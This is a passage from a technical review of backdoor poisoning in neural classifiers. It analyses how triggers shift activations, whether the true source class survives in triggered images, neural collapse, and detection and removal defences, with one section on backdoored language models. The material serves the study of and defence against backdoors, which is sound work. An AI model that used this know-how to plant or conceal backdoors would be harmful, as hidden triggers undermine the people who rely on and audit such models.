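*Kill it with FIRE* reports a similar regularity in convolutional networks, the older type that most of the earlier studies used. In at least one layer, a trigger usually moves different images in nearly the same direction, although the layer depends on the attack. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) expresses this idea as a formula:

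activations with the trigger = activations without it + δ

If the trigger changes every image's representation by the same δ, it can determine the label while leaving the source residue intact. Two triggered images from different classes would then be as far apart as their clean versions. Evidence that the trigger dominates is therefore not evidence against a large source residue.

A dominant trigger also does not always produce a visible gap between poisoned and clean images. The plots in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* show that the two groups separate under some attacks and mix under others. The paper attributes the difference to the type of trigger or to how well the network represents features. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) found that the two groups were not clearly separable on GTSRB in the layer before the fully connected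 ones. In Granziol's CIFAR-10 network, the trigger moved the average of every other class most of the way to the target class. A trigger that controls the output can therefore move images close to genuine members of the target class rather than into a distant group of their own.

### An overpowering signal or a separate rule

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, give two explanations of why poisoned and clean images with the same label so often separate. They present both as complementary heuristics.

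The first explanation, attributed to Tran and colleagues, is that to move an image out of its true class, the network learns a response to the trigger strong enough to outweigh all the image's other features. Only poisoned images produce this response, so they separate from the clean ones.

The second explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut rule, "if the trigger is present, predict the target class", and does not use the content of poisoned images. Fitting the poison is then almost a different task from recognising objects, so there is no particular reason to expect similar activations for images that the network classifies by different rules.

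The two explanations have different implications for source residue. If the trigger signal overpowers the source features, those features remain in place but are outweighed, as in extractor A. Triggered images from different classes should then remain distinguishable, and the true class may still have a fairly high score. Images that clearly belong to another class should also need a stronger trigger signal to convert than images that don't clearly belong to any class.

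If the network applies a separate rule to triggered images, less residue should remain, at least in the directions that affect the class scores. The final layer is linear, so it applies the same rule to triggered and clean images. Any stop-sign features that reach it in their usual form will add to the stop score, with or without a sticker. For content to have no influence, earlier layers must remove those features, as in extractor B, or move them into directions that the final layer's weights map to zero. In the second case, someone examining the activations could still find the source class.

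The GTSRB results with one source class fit the first explanation better. If the network had used a rule based only on the trigger, it should have assigned other triggered signs to class 0 about as often as it assigned images of no class there. With ten source classes, the rates were 95.8% and 100%, which fit either explanation. The source features might have disappeared, or the trigger signal might have become strong enough to outweigh the features of almost any sign.

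Iwahana and colleagues found that a trigger's average effect resembles the smallest shift that moves every image into the target class. This may still be compatible with an excessively strong signal. The shift has to be large enough for the most resistant image, so it is larger than most images need, and a trigger close to this minimum could overpower the content of a typical image.

Subtracting the average trigger shift from the penultimate-layer activations can help distinguish the explanations, as long as the average covers several source classes. With extractor A, this removes the sticker's contribution and leaves each image's own features, so the true label should return. With extractor B, those features are gone, and the subtraction can restore only a mixture of features from all the classes in the average. If the average came from stop signs alone, the subtraction would restore the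 lost stop-sign features, and the label "stop" would return with both extractors.

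## How to divide the gap between content and trigger

Asking how much of a gap the trigger causes assumes that the gap has parts that add up to the whole. The papers discussed so far do not define those parts, but the average activations of four groups of images can supply a definition. For a backdoored network with target class t, source class s and trigger τ, let

- m(t) be the average for clean target images,
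- m(s) the average for clean source images,
- m(t,τ) the average for target images with the trigger, and
- m(s,τ) the average for source images with the trigger.

In dirty-label poisoning, the gap that detection methods look for is

G = m(s,τ) − m(t)

### Two routes across the gap

One can get from a clean speed limit sign to a stickered stop sign by changing the content and the sticker one at a time. The *trigger-first* split puts the sticker on the speed limit sign and then swaps the sign for a stop sign:

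G = [m(t,τ) − m(t)] + [m(s,τ) − m(t,τ)]

The *content-first* split swaps the signs and then adds the sticker:

G = [m(s) − m(t)] + [m(s,τ) − m(s)]

Both equations are exact because the intermediate average cancels, but their content steps measure different things. In the trigger-first equation, the content step compares two groups that both carry the trigger, so it measures how much content still matters once the trigger is present. In the content-first equation, the content step compares clean images, so it includes differences that the trigger may erase.

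The splits differ by an *interaction* term:

I = m(s,τ) − m(s) − m(t,τ) + m(t)

The interaction is zero if the trigger moves the averages of both classes by the same vector. Otherwise, the interaction is part of the content step in the trigger-first split and part of the trigger step in the content-first split.

Squared lengths add a further complication. For any two steps a and b,

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2a·b

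The last part, the cross term, is negative when one step partly undoes the other.

A network with two activations illustrates both problems. The first activation responds to source-class content and the second to the trigger. The averages are:

| Class | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Target | (0, 0) | (0, 6) |
| Source | (10, 0) | (2, 6) |

The gap is (2, 6), and its squared length is 4 + 36 = 40. The two splits divide it as follows:

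| Split | Trigger step | Content step | Squared trigger step | Squared content step | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger-first | (0, 6) | (2, 0) | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Content-first | (−8, 6) | (10, 0) | 100 | 100 | −160 |

The interaction is (−8, 0) because the trigger removes 8 of the 10 units of source content. In the trigger-first split, the trigger accounts for 90% of the squared gap and content for 10%. In the content-first split, the squared length of each step is 2.5 times the squared gap, so the squares do not give meaningful percentages.

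Measuring how far each step goes in the direction of the gap removes the cross term, but the order of the steps still affects the result. The trigger's share is 90% if the trigger comes first and 50% if the content does. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does in game theory, gives 70%, but that is not the answer to either of the original questions. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the order is stated with it.

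The trigger-first split is closer to the idea of source residue, but its content step also counts missing target-class features. For example, in the invented stop sign network, clean speed limit signs have average activations of (0, 5.5, 0). Under extractor B, the stickered stop sign has activations of (0, 0, 4), with no stop-sign features left. The squared gap is 46.25.

How this gap divides depends on what the sticker does to a speed limit sign. If the sign keeps its speed limit features, its activations are (0, 5.5, 4), and the content step makes up 65% of the squared gap, all of it because the stop sign lacks speed limit features. If the sticker erases those features too, the stickered speed limit sign has activations (0, 0, 4), and the trigger step makes up the whole gap. Neither case contains any source residue. Isolating the residue would require comparing triggered images from two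 source classes, such as stickered stop signs and stickered warning signs.

### Evidence about the interaction

Experiments that compare each image with its own triggered copy measure the content-first trigger step, m(s,τ) − m(s). In the two-activation example, this step is (−8, 6), so most of it is lost content.

Iwahana and colleagues approximate the network's output for a triggered image by adding the average shift to the clean image's activations. This works well only if the trigger shifts different images' activations in much the same way. *UNICORN* (2023), a method for reconstructing unknown triggers, also writes an activation vector as the sum of a compromised part and a benign part. It proposes that when the compromised part is close enough to the backdoor's characteristic vector, the network gives the target label regardless of the benign part. Any vector can be written as such a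 sum, so the decomposition does not establish that the trigger leaves the benign part unchanged.

Subtracting the average shift from triggered images roughly tests whether the trigger affects all images in the same way. *Kill it with FIRE* did this at several layers of a CIFAR-10 network. Subtraction after the last block restored the correct label for 78.6% of images with a patch trigger and 50.6% of images with a pattern blended over them. At the best earlier layers, the figures were 91.7% and 93.0%. In the vision transformers of Karayalçin and colleagues, subtraction at one selected layer restored 53.8% of labels on average. The trigger's effect in these layers evidently varied between images. But some of that variation may be within classes, and would then not appear in an interaction calculated from class averages.

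Granziol's CIFAR-10 distances put firmer limits on the interaction. Measured from the clean target average, every source average was at least 5.1 away without the trigger and at most 1.8 away with it, and the triggered target average was 1.9 away. The interaction must make up the difference, so its length was at least

5.1 − 1.8 − 1.9 = 1.4

for every source class. The triggered source and target averages could also be at most 1.8 + 1.9 = 3.7 apart. The trigger had therefore removed more than a quarter of the distance between each source class and the target class. It may have removed nearly all of it, since the three distances are compatible with a remaining content step of almost zero.

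### How large a gap the spectral method needs

Tran and colleagues proved a lemma about when a gap is large enough for their spectral method to find the poison. Suppose poisoned images make up a fraction ε of the images with a given label, where ε is less than one half. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of both the clean and the poisoned group in every direction. The lemma states that the groups are *ε-spectrally separable* if

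squared gap between the averages ≥ 6σ²/ε

This means that, along the direction in which the combined set varies most, fewer than a fraction ε of the clean images lie farther than some cutoff from the overall average, and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned images lie nearer than that cutoff.

The proof has two parts. First, combining the groups adds variance along the line between their averages, equal to ε(1 − ε) times the squared gap. If the gap is large enough, this outweighs the variance within the groups, so the direction of greatest variance lies close to that line. Second, by Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction ε of a group can be more than σ/√ε from its average in any one direction. A gap a few times this size leaves room for a cutoff, so rarer poison needs a larger gap.

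The lemma uses only the size of the gap, so it cannot show whether the content or the trigger was responsible. In the two-activation example, let σ² = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. The threshold is then 6 × 0.5/0.1 = 30, which the squared gap of 40 exceeds. In the trigger-first split, the trigger step has a squared size of 36 and would pass on its own, while the content step, at 4, would not. In the content-first split, each step has a squared size of 100 and would pass on its own.

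Failing the condition also does not mean that the method will fail. A version of the lemma for finite samples requires 10σ²/ε, which is 50 here, so even the whole gap falls short. Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary. The lemma covers distributions of almost any shape, so its requirement is conservative. If both groups were normally distributed with variance 0.5 in every direction, a squared gap of about 6 would meet the definition.

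The paper's measurements also fall below the threshold. For planes labelled as birds, the gap is about 68, so its square is about 4,600, while the variance of the clean birds alone puts the threshold at 18,800 or more. The method still missed only 7 of the 500 poisoned planes.

### Poison from many source classes

Mixing source classes changes what the average gap contains. Suppose each class has its own feature, at right angles to the others, and every image has a strength of 2 on its class's feature. The trigger adds 6 in its own direction and does not change the class features, so there is no interaction.

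Every poisoned image then differs from the clean target average by 6 in the trigger direction, by −2 on the missing target feature and by 2 on its own source feature. The trigger part is the same for all poisoned images, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The source part points in a different direction for each class, so averaging over k equally common classes reduces its squared length from 4 to 4/k. The remaining 4 − 4/k is variance among the poisoned images.

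| Source classes | Trigger part of squared gap | Missing target feature | Source features | Added variance in each direction between source classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 4 | 4 | – |
| 2 | 36 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 36 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using more source classes therefore makes the average gap a better measure of the trigger, but averaging doesn't remove the effect of the missing target feature, because every source class lacks it.

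The extra variance can also make the lemma inapplicable. With two source classes, the limit σ² rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the threshold for the squared gap rises from 30 to 150, well above its actual value of 42. The poison would still be easy to find in practice, because when only a tenth of the images are poisoned, the gap adds 3.8 to the variance of the whole set and the spread between source classes adds 0.2.

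The spread among triggered images is thus a better place to look for source residue than their distance from the target class, though this spread can be small. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) plots the activations of a backdoored network trained on unlabeled CIFAR-10 images. Clean images formed separate clusters by class, while triggered images from different classes were mixed together, at least in the plot's two dimensions.

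### Removing the target class's own features

In 2025, Yang and colleagues tried to separate trigger features from the features that normally identify a class, which they call *intrinsic* features. Their method, *class subspace orthogonalization*, helps a defender who has a trained network and a few clean images per class but no access to the training data.

Many detectors for this situation compute a number for each class and flag any class whose number is an outlier. For example, MMBD searches for the input that makes one class's score exceed all the others by the largest margin. A backdoor tends to increase this margin for the target class. But an ordinary class with very distinctive features can also have a large margin, which may make the effect of a weak trigger hard to distinguish. Yang and colleagues therefore suppress each class's intrinsic features during the search, so that ordinary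 classes have little that could produce a large margin and the target class still has the trigger.

Their motivating example is a linear classifier in which each class's weights are a positive combination of that class's training examples. For the target class, the combination also includes a poisoned example b. If the search is limited to inputs orthogonal to all of a class's clean examples, the highest possible score for an ordinary class is zero. For the target class, it is a positive weight times the length of the part of b outside the span of the clean target examples.

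In this argument, b is a source-class image plus the trigger, so removing the target class's features leaves both the trigger and any source features that the target class does not share. This is enough to detect a backdoor, but it does not separate the trigger from the leftover source features.

In a real network, the method learns a mask for each class from its clean images. The mask gives each activation a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that the retained activations identify the class well and the discarded ones identify it badly. During the search, the method penalises inputs whose activations point in a similar direction to the class's masked activations.

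In tests on CIFAR-10 networks with one source class and a patch trigger, MMBD found the backdoor and its target class in 66% of trials without the added penalty and in 96% with it. The penalty also cut the false alarm rate on clean networks from 14% to 4%. With a trigger that warps the image, it raised detection only from 0% to 20%.

Yang and colleagues also measured how similar various groups of images were to the target class's intrinsic features. They used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, and counted negative values as zero. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a late layer.

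| Trigger | Clean source images | Triggered source images | Clean target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Faint chessboard | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Single pixel | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Blended patch | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Image warping | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Different pattern for each image | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Label-consistent attack | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Reduced colour depth | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

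With six of the eight triggers, the triggered source images were no more similar to the target class than the clean ones were, so these triggers evidently changed the label without reproducing the target class's usual features. The other two, which use per-image patterns and reduced colour depth, more than doubled the similarity, so their effect overlaps with ordinary target content.

A lower similarity does not show that source features disappeared. If the trigger adds a component at right angles to the target features, the vector becomes longer and its cosine similarity with those features falls, even if everything else stays the same. The table also lacks triggered target images, so it cannot show whether the trigger changes the target class's own features.

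An attacker can deliberately blur the distinction between content and trigger. Yang and colleagues built a trigger from pieces of a dog's face and used "dog" as the target class. When they blended the trigger in at 80% strength, the similarity between triggered images and the dog class was 0.64, close to the 0.67 among clean dog images. Detection still worked in 90% of trials. But a dog's face on a picture of a cat is both a trigger and target-class content, so how to divide the gap between the two depends partly on how they are defined.

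### What a decisive experiment would compare

Measuring both splits requires all four groups of images, and a few further comparisons would rule out other causes:

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Target images with and without the trigger | The trigger's effect where no content from another class is present |
| Images from several source classes with and without the trigger | The interaction, and the differences that remain between triggered source classes |
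| Source images with a similar mark that played no part in the attack | The effect of covering part of an image or adding an unfamiliar pattern |
| The same images and trigger in a network trained without poison | How much of the trigger's effect the network learned from the poison |
| A network trained on relabelled source images without a trigger | The gap that wrong labels and source content produce by themselves |

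The images should come from a test set, because a network can memorise individual training examples. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with several triggers, target classes and training runs.

Small samples would exaggerate the source residue. Suppose a layer has 512 activations, each with a variance of 0.5, and each average comes from 100 images. Random error alone adds about

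512 × 0.5 × (1/100 + 1/100) = 5.1

to the squared distance between two averages. That is more than the content step of 4 in the two-activation example. One remedy is to estimate the difference separately from two halves of the data and take the dot product of the results, because independent errors cancel on average.

The network's response to triggered target images is hard to interpret. An ordinary dirty-label attack need not include any such images in its training data, so the response may be partly accidental. This is a reason to report both splits. Class averages also omit the variation among images of the same class, whereas Tang and colleagues model a representation as a class identity plus this variation.

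No published study seems to have run the whole experiment, but several have run parts of it. Granziol's distances involve all four groups, but distances from a single point do not determine the two splits. *UNIT* (2024), a paper on removing backdoors, includes a clean network for comparison. It used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images to examine the 1% of neurons in one layer that mattered most for triggered images. Triggers substantially changed the activity of these neurons in backdoored networks. *UNIT* used a standard patch for the clean network, which had no trigger of its own.

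Yang and colleagues relabelled triggered images from the source class and also added triggered images from other classes with their correct labels, so the network had to use the trigger and the content together. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, this reduced the share of triggered images from those other classes that the network classified as the target class from 54% to 25%. With a single-pixel trigger, the share fell from 36% to 4%. The interaction between trigger and content should be larger in such networks, so researchers could also use them to check whether their measurements can detect it.

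The closest thing to a controlled experiment comes from *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which compared clean and poisoned language models on source-class texts with and without a trigger. It measured how far the target label's score exceeded the source label's. In three dirty-label attacks on a news classifier, adding the trigger to a clean model's input, or poisoning the weights without adding the trigger, had little effect on this difference. Between 86.6% and 97.0% of the total shift appeared only when both were present. This interaction is between the trigger and the poisoned weights, not between the trigger and the content.

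Zeng and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature that favoured the source label had an average activation between 13.0 and 15.6 in the other three conditions, but fell to 0.0 when the poisoned model received triggered text. Across the three attacks, between 9 and 19 of the 60 features that contributed most to the shift followed this pattern. The backdoor therefore worked partly by switching off features that had supported the true class. Other source features may have survived, because the researchers selected features for their effect on the shift between these two labels. They also did not test triggered texts from the target class, which could show whether the trigger switches off source-class features in particular or suppresses ordinary content in general.

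## Whether a shared label erases the true class

Source-class features could disappear even without a trigger. Training rewards a network for giving the same answer to all images with the same label, and this alone might make their activations similar. Researchers can test this by giving images of different classes the same label without adding a trigger.

### Neural collapse

In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described what happens when training continues long after a network has learned to classify every training example correctly. The penultimate-layer activations of examples with the same label gather near a single point, an effect they called *neural collapse*. The usual measure of it compares the spread of activations within labels with the spread between labels:

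NC1 = (1/C) × trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here C is the number of labels. Σ_W is the covariance of the activations around their own label's average, and Σ_B is the covariance of the label averages around the overall average. The symbol † marks the pseudo-inverse, which works like division in the directions where Σ_B is not zero. NC1 approaches zero as the activations collapse onto their label averages.

Under full collapse, all training images labelled "speed limit" would have the same penultimate-layer activations, whether they showed stickered stop signs, stickered warning signs or real speed limit signs. The activations could not differ by source class or by whether the trigger was present, so activation clustering and spectral signatures could not detect the poisoned images. Whenever either method does detect them from these activations, collapse must be incomplete.

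A low NC1 is also weaker evidence than full collapse that the true class has been erased. With C labels, the label averages differ in at most C − 1 directions, and NC1 doesn't measure variation in the others. With five labels and 512 penultimate activations, it measures variation in at most four of the 512 directions.

### Ten classes under five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether the true class survives collapse. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained ResNet-18 using only the five merged labels. NC1 fell during training, as in earlier studies of collapse.

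To look for remaining differences, they calculated the average squared distance between the activations of every two original classes:

D(i, j) = average of ‖h − h′‖², with h from class i and h′ from class j

When two classes shared a label, the activations depended on both the label and the image content. Images of the same original class drew together first, and the two classes in each pair drew together later. At the end of training, paired classes were close to each other, but images of the same original class were still closer. If the label alone had determined the activations, an airplane would have been as close to a dog as to another airplane.

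The difference remained after 1,000 passes through the training data. A two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the images with the merged label still showed separate clusters for the two original classes. t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so the plot cannot show how big the difference was.

To recover the ten original classes, the researchers next reduced the activations within each merged label to two dimensions with t-SNE and split them into two clusters, which gave ten reconstructed labels. They then trained a linear classifier to predict these labels from the original activations. On the CIFAR-10 test set, it identified the true class with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Guessing between the two classes in each merged label would give at most about 50%. However, the researchers supplied the number of original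 classes and matched the reconstructed labels to real classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy.

An invented example shows how near-complete collapse is compatible with such good recovery. Suppose a network has one activation and two labels, whose average activations are 0 and 10. Within each label, half the images come from one original class and lie around 0.5 above the average, and the other half come from another class and lie around 0.5 below it. Each half has a standard deviation of 0.05. NC1 is then only about 0.005, because the spread within each label is small compared with the distance between labels. But the two original classes within a label are 20 standard deviations apart, so the activation still identifies the true class almost perfectly.

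The effect depended on how different the merged classes were. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu trained a network on CIFAR-100's 20 official groups of five related classes. Bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also mixed together. When the researchers grouped the 100 classes at random, the original classes separated much better. Residual source-class features may therefore be harder to find when the source classes resemble one another, as different speed limit signs do.

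The effect also depended on the network's architecture. DenseNet-121 gave results similar to ResNet-18, but in a VGG network, inputs were about as close to those from the other class in their pair as to those from their own, even early in training. The researchers could not explain this exception. The strength of the effect also varied with the learning rate and with weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small.

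### Why unlabelled differences can survive

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu also proved that such differences can survive in a much simpler network. Their data are random points in four clusters whose centres are at right angles to one another. Two clusters have one label and two have the other. The network has a single hidden layer, and training changes only the weights leading into it. After training, with high probability, two points from the same cluster have much closer activations than two points from different clusters with the same label.

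Because the starting weights are random, a neuron can learn to distinguish two clusters that share a label. During the period the theorem covers, a neuron's response to a cluster centre changes at a rate roughly proportional to the square of that response. Suppose a neuron starts with a positive response to cluster 1 and a negative response to cluster 2, and training on their shared label increases both responses. The response to cluster 1 grows faster and faster, while the response to cluster 2 rises towards zero and slows as it approaches. The neuron ends up responding mainly to cluster 1. About a quarter of the neurons start this way, and another quarter start with the signs reversed.

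The proof requires far more input dimensions than training points, and it covers only a limited number of training steps, while responses are still small. It does not rule out the two clusters merging if training continued indefinitely.

### How poison differs from a merged class

In the merged CIFAR-10 data, every dog had the label "airplane or dog". Dog features were good evidence for that label, so training rewarded the network for detecting them. The clean digits in Chen and colleagues' merged "7+" class are a similar case.

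Because clean stop signs keep the label "stop", training pushes the network to outweigh or remove stop-sign features when a stop sign has the sticker, a pressure that was absent in the merged data. The merged classes were also equal in size, whereas poisoned images are often a small minority of the images with their label.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu ran a second experiment that comes closer to this conflict. They randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels, for 20 labels in total. No general feature distinguished, say, dogs with the first label from dogs with the second, so the network had to memorise each image's label. At first the activations formed ten groups, one for each original class. By the end of training the network had separated the two halves of each class further, but they were still closer to each other than to other classes, so the different labels had not entirely removed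 the similarity in content. However, both labels were new, and neither belonged to a class with content of its own.

### Wrong labels without a trigger

Images with wrong labels and no trigger make a closer comparison, because their true class conflicts with their assigned label. Networks usually learn these wrong labels late. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) followed simple fully connected networks trained with 20% to 80% of the labels corrupted. At 20%, the networks still predicted the true class for 96% of the corrupted images after five passes through the data. Memorisation began after 10 to 12 passes, and after 200 the networks gave 96% to 98% of the corrupted images their wrong labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes the same two stages in a small convolutional network, which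 first learns features shared by a class and then memorises details of individual images.

These studies do not measure where the mislabelled images lie in the penultimate layer. *Towards Harnessing Feature Embedding for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2022) plotted the activations of CIFAR-10 networks trained with 45% asymmetric noise, in which the wrong label depends on the true class. Such noise is more like a dirty-label attack with one source class than random relabelling is. Early in training, the wrong labels affected the activations less than they affected the networks' predictions.

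Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, followed networks' activations as they memorised wrong labels. They randomly permuted half the labels in CIFAR-100 and trained a VGG-16 network until it fitted more than 99% of the training set. They analysed the mislabelled images twice, grouping them once by training label and once by true class.

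When test accuracy peaked, the final-layer features separated mislabelled images by true class, and the random labels were mixed together. After memorisation, the features separated the images by random label instead, and a two-dimensional plot no longer showed distinct true classes. The early layers grouped images by true class throughout. Undoing the later training of only the last convolutional layer restored test accuracy to more than 90% of its best value, so most of the damage was in the late layers.

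This is the strongest evidence that training on wrong labels can move images away from their true class, but it does not show that source residue disappeared. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the mislabelled half of each class was spread over 100 labels, with two or three images per label. If each label had its own distant cluster, images of one true class would be scattered, even with small differences between true classes remaining inside every cluster. The merged-label experiment found such small differences. To detect them here, researchers would have to compare images with the same wrong label but different true classes.

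Stephenson and colleagues also found that true classes became harder to separate in the late layers for test images, which had no training labels. Some of the lost separability may therefore come from a general decline in the features. *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (2019) found a similar pattern by training linear classifiers on features from each of the four blocks of a ResNet-18. Memorising wrong labels made the last block's features less useful for a new task, while earlier features remained useful, except when 80% of the labels were random.

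The 2019 paper also mapped which parts of an image supported the network's answer. For a picture of candles mislabelled "lobster", the network used the whole lamp instead of just the candles. For a bridge mislabelled "dock", it did not use a characteristic part of the bridge. These examples suggest that a network can fit a wrong label partly by using less of the true content, as extractor B does in the invented stop sign network.

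Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, studied rates of mislabelling closer to those in poisoning attacks. In their main experiments, they trained networks on two classes and gave 2.5% to 40% of the images a random label. Half of the random labels would be correct by chance, so about 1.25% to 20% of all labels were wrong. They measured memorisation by summing the distances between each relabelled image's activations and the average activations of test images from its original class.

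In an example with handwritten digits, the average activation for 1s mislabelled as 0 moved close to the average for real 0s. The activations for 1s in the test set also became more spread out. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the network having to separate similar images, since moving a few 1s far from the rest makes it place other 1s less consistently. Across their experiments, the spread of test activations grew roughly in proportion to memorisation, as long as memorisation was not too large. A backdoored network can avoid much of this added spread, because a trigger marks the images it has to move.

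A small share of mislabelled images can thus end up near the class named by their label. With only two classes, however, every image mislabelled as 0 comes from class 1, so there is no second source class to compare it with. The main experiments also used only two penultimate activations, which leaves little room for differences that do not affect the label.

Wrong labels without a trigger are also a limited control because researchers can measure their effect only on training images. The network has memorised particular images, and nothing in a new image of a 1 indicates that the network should call it a 0. Researchers can add a trigger, however, to any test image.

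### Collapse in backdoored networks

In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) compared clean and backdoored networks. For each poisoning rate, they took that share of images from every class except the target, added a trigger and relabeled them as the target class. The table gives NC1 and the share of training images whose activations lay nearest to the average of a class other than the one the network predicted. The second measure is averaged over classes and would be zero under full collapse.

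| Data set | Poisoning rate | NC1 | Nearest average belongs to another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |
| GTSRB | 5% | 1.35 | 1.7% |
| GTSRB | 10% | 2.25 | 6.9% |
| GTSRB | 20% | 5.06 | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 0.89 | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.92 | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 0.88 | 0.01% |

Poisoning clearly weakened collapse on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, there was no significant difference in either measure. The paper describes collapse on CIFAR-100 as significantly weaker too, but the NC1 values there hardly differ.

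Neither result measures the gap between poisoned and genuine images. At a 5% rate on CIFAR-100, the target label has about 2,475 poisoned images and 500 genuine ones, but NC1 is averaged over 100 labels, so even a large spread within the target label could have little effect on it. On GTSRB, each of the 43 classes can contribute at most 2.3 percentage points to the last column. A figure of 16.8% therefore means that at least eight classes were affected, and much of the disruption must have been outside the target class.

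The distance between poisoned and genuine images also depends on the training method. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) compared ordinary training with a method that favours weights whose error stays low when they change slightly. The second method left poisoned images farther from the average of the clean target images. It also strengthened the neurons related to the backdoor, which suggests that a larger response to the trigger widened the gap.

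Granziol argues that neural collapse should draw triggered images towards the average of the target class, and gives figures for a CIFAR-10 network that support this. Clean target images were typically 2.2 from their own average, and the triggered average of every other class was closer to it than that. Triggered images were also less spread out than clean ones in every class, in some by more than half.

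The same figures show that source residue remained. Among the nine other classes, the closest triggered average was 1.1 from the clean target average and the farthest was 1.8, so these two averages must be at least 0.7 apart, or about 0.6 allowing for rounding. All these images had the same trigger, so the difference depends on their source class. The trigger may have failed on some images of the farther class, which would increase the distance, but that failure would also be an effect of the true class. This is only a minimum for one network, and the actual distance could be much larger.

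### Why the share remains unknown

The merged-label experiments show that a common label need not erase the true class, and Granziol's distances show that some of it can survive in a backdoored network as well. Neither result shows how much of the gap between poisoned and clean images this residue accounts for. The merged classes have no trigger, so they supply only two of the four averages needed to separate the residue's part of the gap from the rest. Granziol's distances do not include the directions in which the averages differ.

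Subtracting the gap in a network trained on mislabelled images from the gap in a backdoored one would not reliably isolate the trigger's part. Suppose the squared gap were 10 without a trigger and 40 with one. The trigger's part would be 30 only if the part due to content stayed at 10 and the two parts were at right angles. But a trigger changes how the network fits the wrong labels. The network no longer has to memorise each image, so it might leave the source features in place and outweigh them, which could raise the content part above 10. It might instead learn to suppress those features whenever the trigger is present, which could reduce the content part almost to zero.

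## Whether the true class can be recovered from triggered activations

Distances between class averages can reveal a trace of the true class, but not whether that trace is enough to identify the class of a single image. A more direct test is to try to recover the class, as Yang, Steinhardt and Hu did for classes that shared a label, using a linear classifier on the penultimate-layer activations. Recovery may be harder in a backdoored network, where training works against the source features.

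Recovering the true class shows more about the backdoored network when it is done from a later layer. A stop sign with a sticker is still visibly a stop sign, and networks trained without the poison usually classify such images correctly. The claim that the backdoored network's early layers represent the stop sign is stronger, and the claim that its penultimate layer does is stronger still. Each layer works from the output of earlier ones, so any information about the true class in the penultimate layer must also have been present earlier, but information in the early layers can be lost before it reaches the penultimate layer.

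### Reversing the trigger's shift

The largest set of recovery measurements comes from Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*. They observed that a trigger changes the activations of different images in a similar direction, which shifts the whole distribution of a neuron's activations. They measured this shift in the penultimate layer with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In CIFAR-10 networks, the average divergence between images with and without a small patch was 0.32 in a backdoored network and 0.002 in a clean one.

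They then asked whether reversing this shift would recover the true label. The defender starts with a backdoored network and a small set of clean images, 100 per class in the main experiments. An existing detection method identifies the target class and estimates the trigger. The defender adds the estimated trigger to the clean images and compares each neuron's activations with and without it.

The defender then corrects each neuron by subtracting one number from its activation and dividing the result by another, choosing these numbers to make the two distributions as similar as possible. Many networks already have batch normalisation layers that do this with a stored mean and standard deviation. In such networks the defender only has to change the stored values, fewer than 10,000 numbers in this case, and can leave the roughly 11 million trained weights as they are. When the original network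 assigns a test image to the target class, the defender uses the corrected network's answer instead.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with each row averaged over five attacks. *Source inference accuracy* is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to their source class. In the one-target attacks, the attacker wants the network to assign every triggered image to the same class. In the all-to-all attacks, the attacker wants each image assigned to the class after its own, as in the digit experiment of Chen and colleagues. Two of the triggers are faint patterns generated by an algorithm, one limited to a few pixels and the other limited in its overall size.

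| Trigger | Attack | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after | Source inference accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | One target | 91.2% → 90.3% | 95.7% → 1.4% | 4.0% → 88.4% |
| Patch | All-to-all | 91.2% → 89.5% | 86.6% → 1.9% | 4.3% → 88.4% |
| Faint chessboard | One target | 91.4% → 90.7% | 96.9% → 1.3% | 2.9% → 87.9% |
| Faint chessboard | All-to-all | 91.0% → 86.2% | 86.9% → 2.0% | 2.6% → 88.2% |
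| Generated, few pixels | One target | 91.4% → 90.7% | 99.9% → 0.3% | 0.1% → 89.2% |
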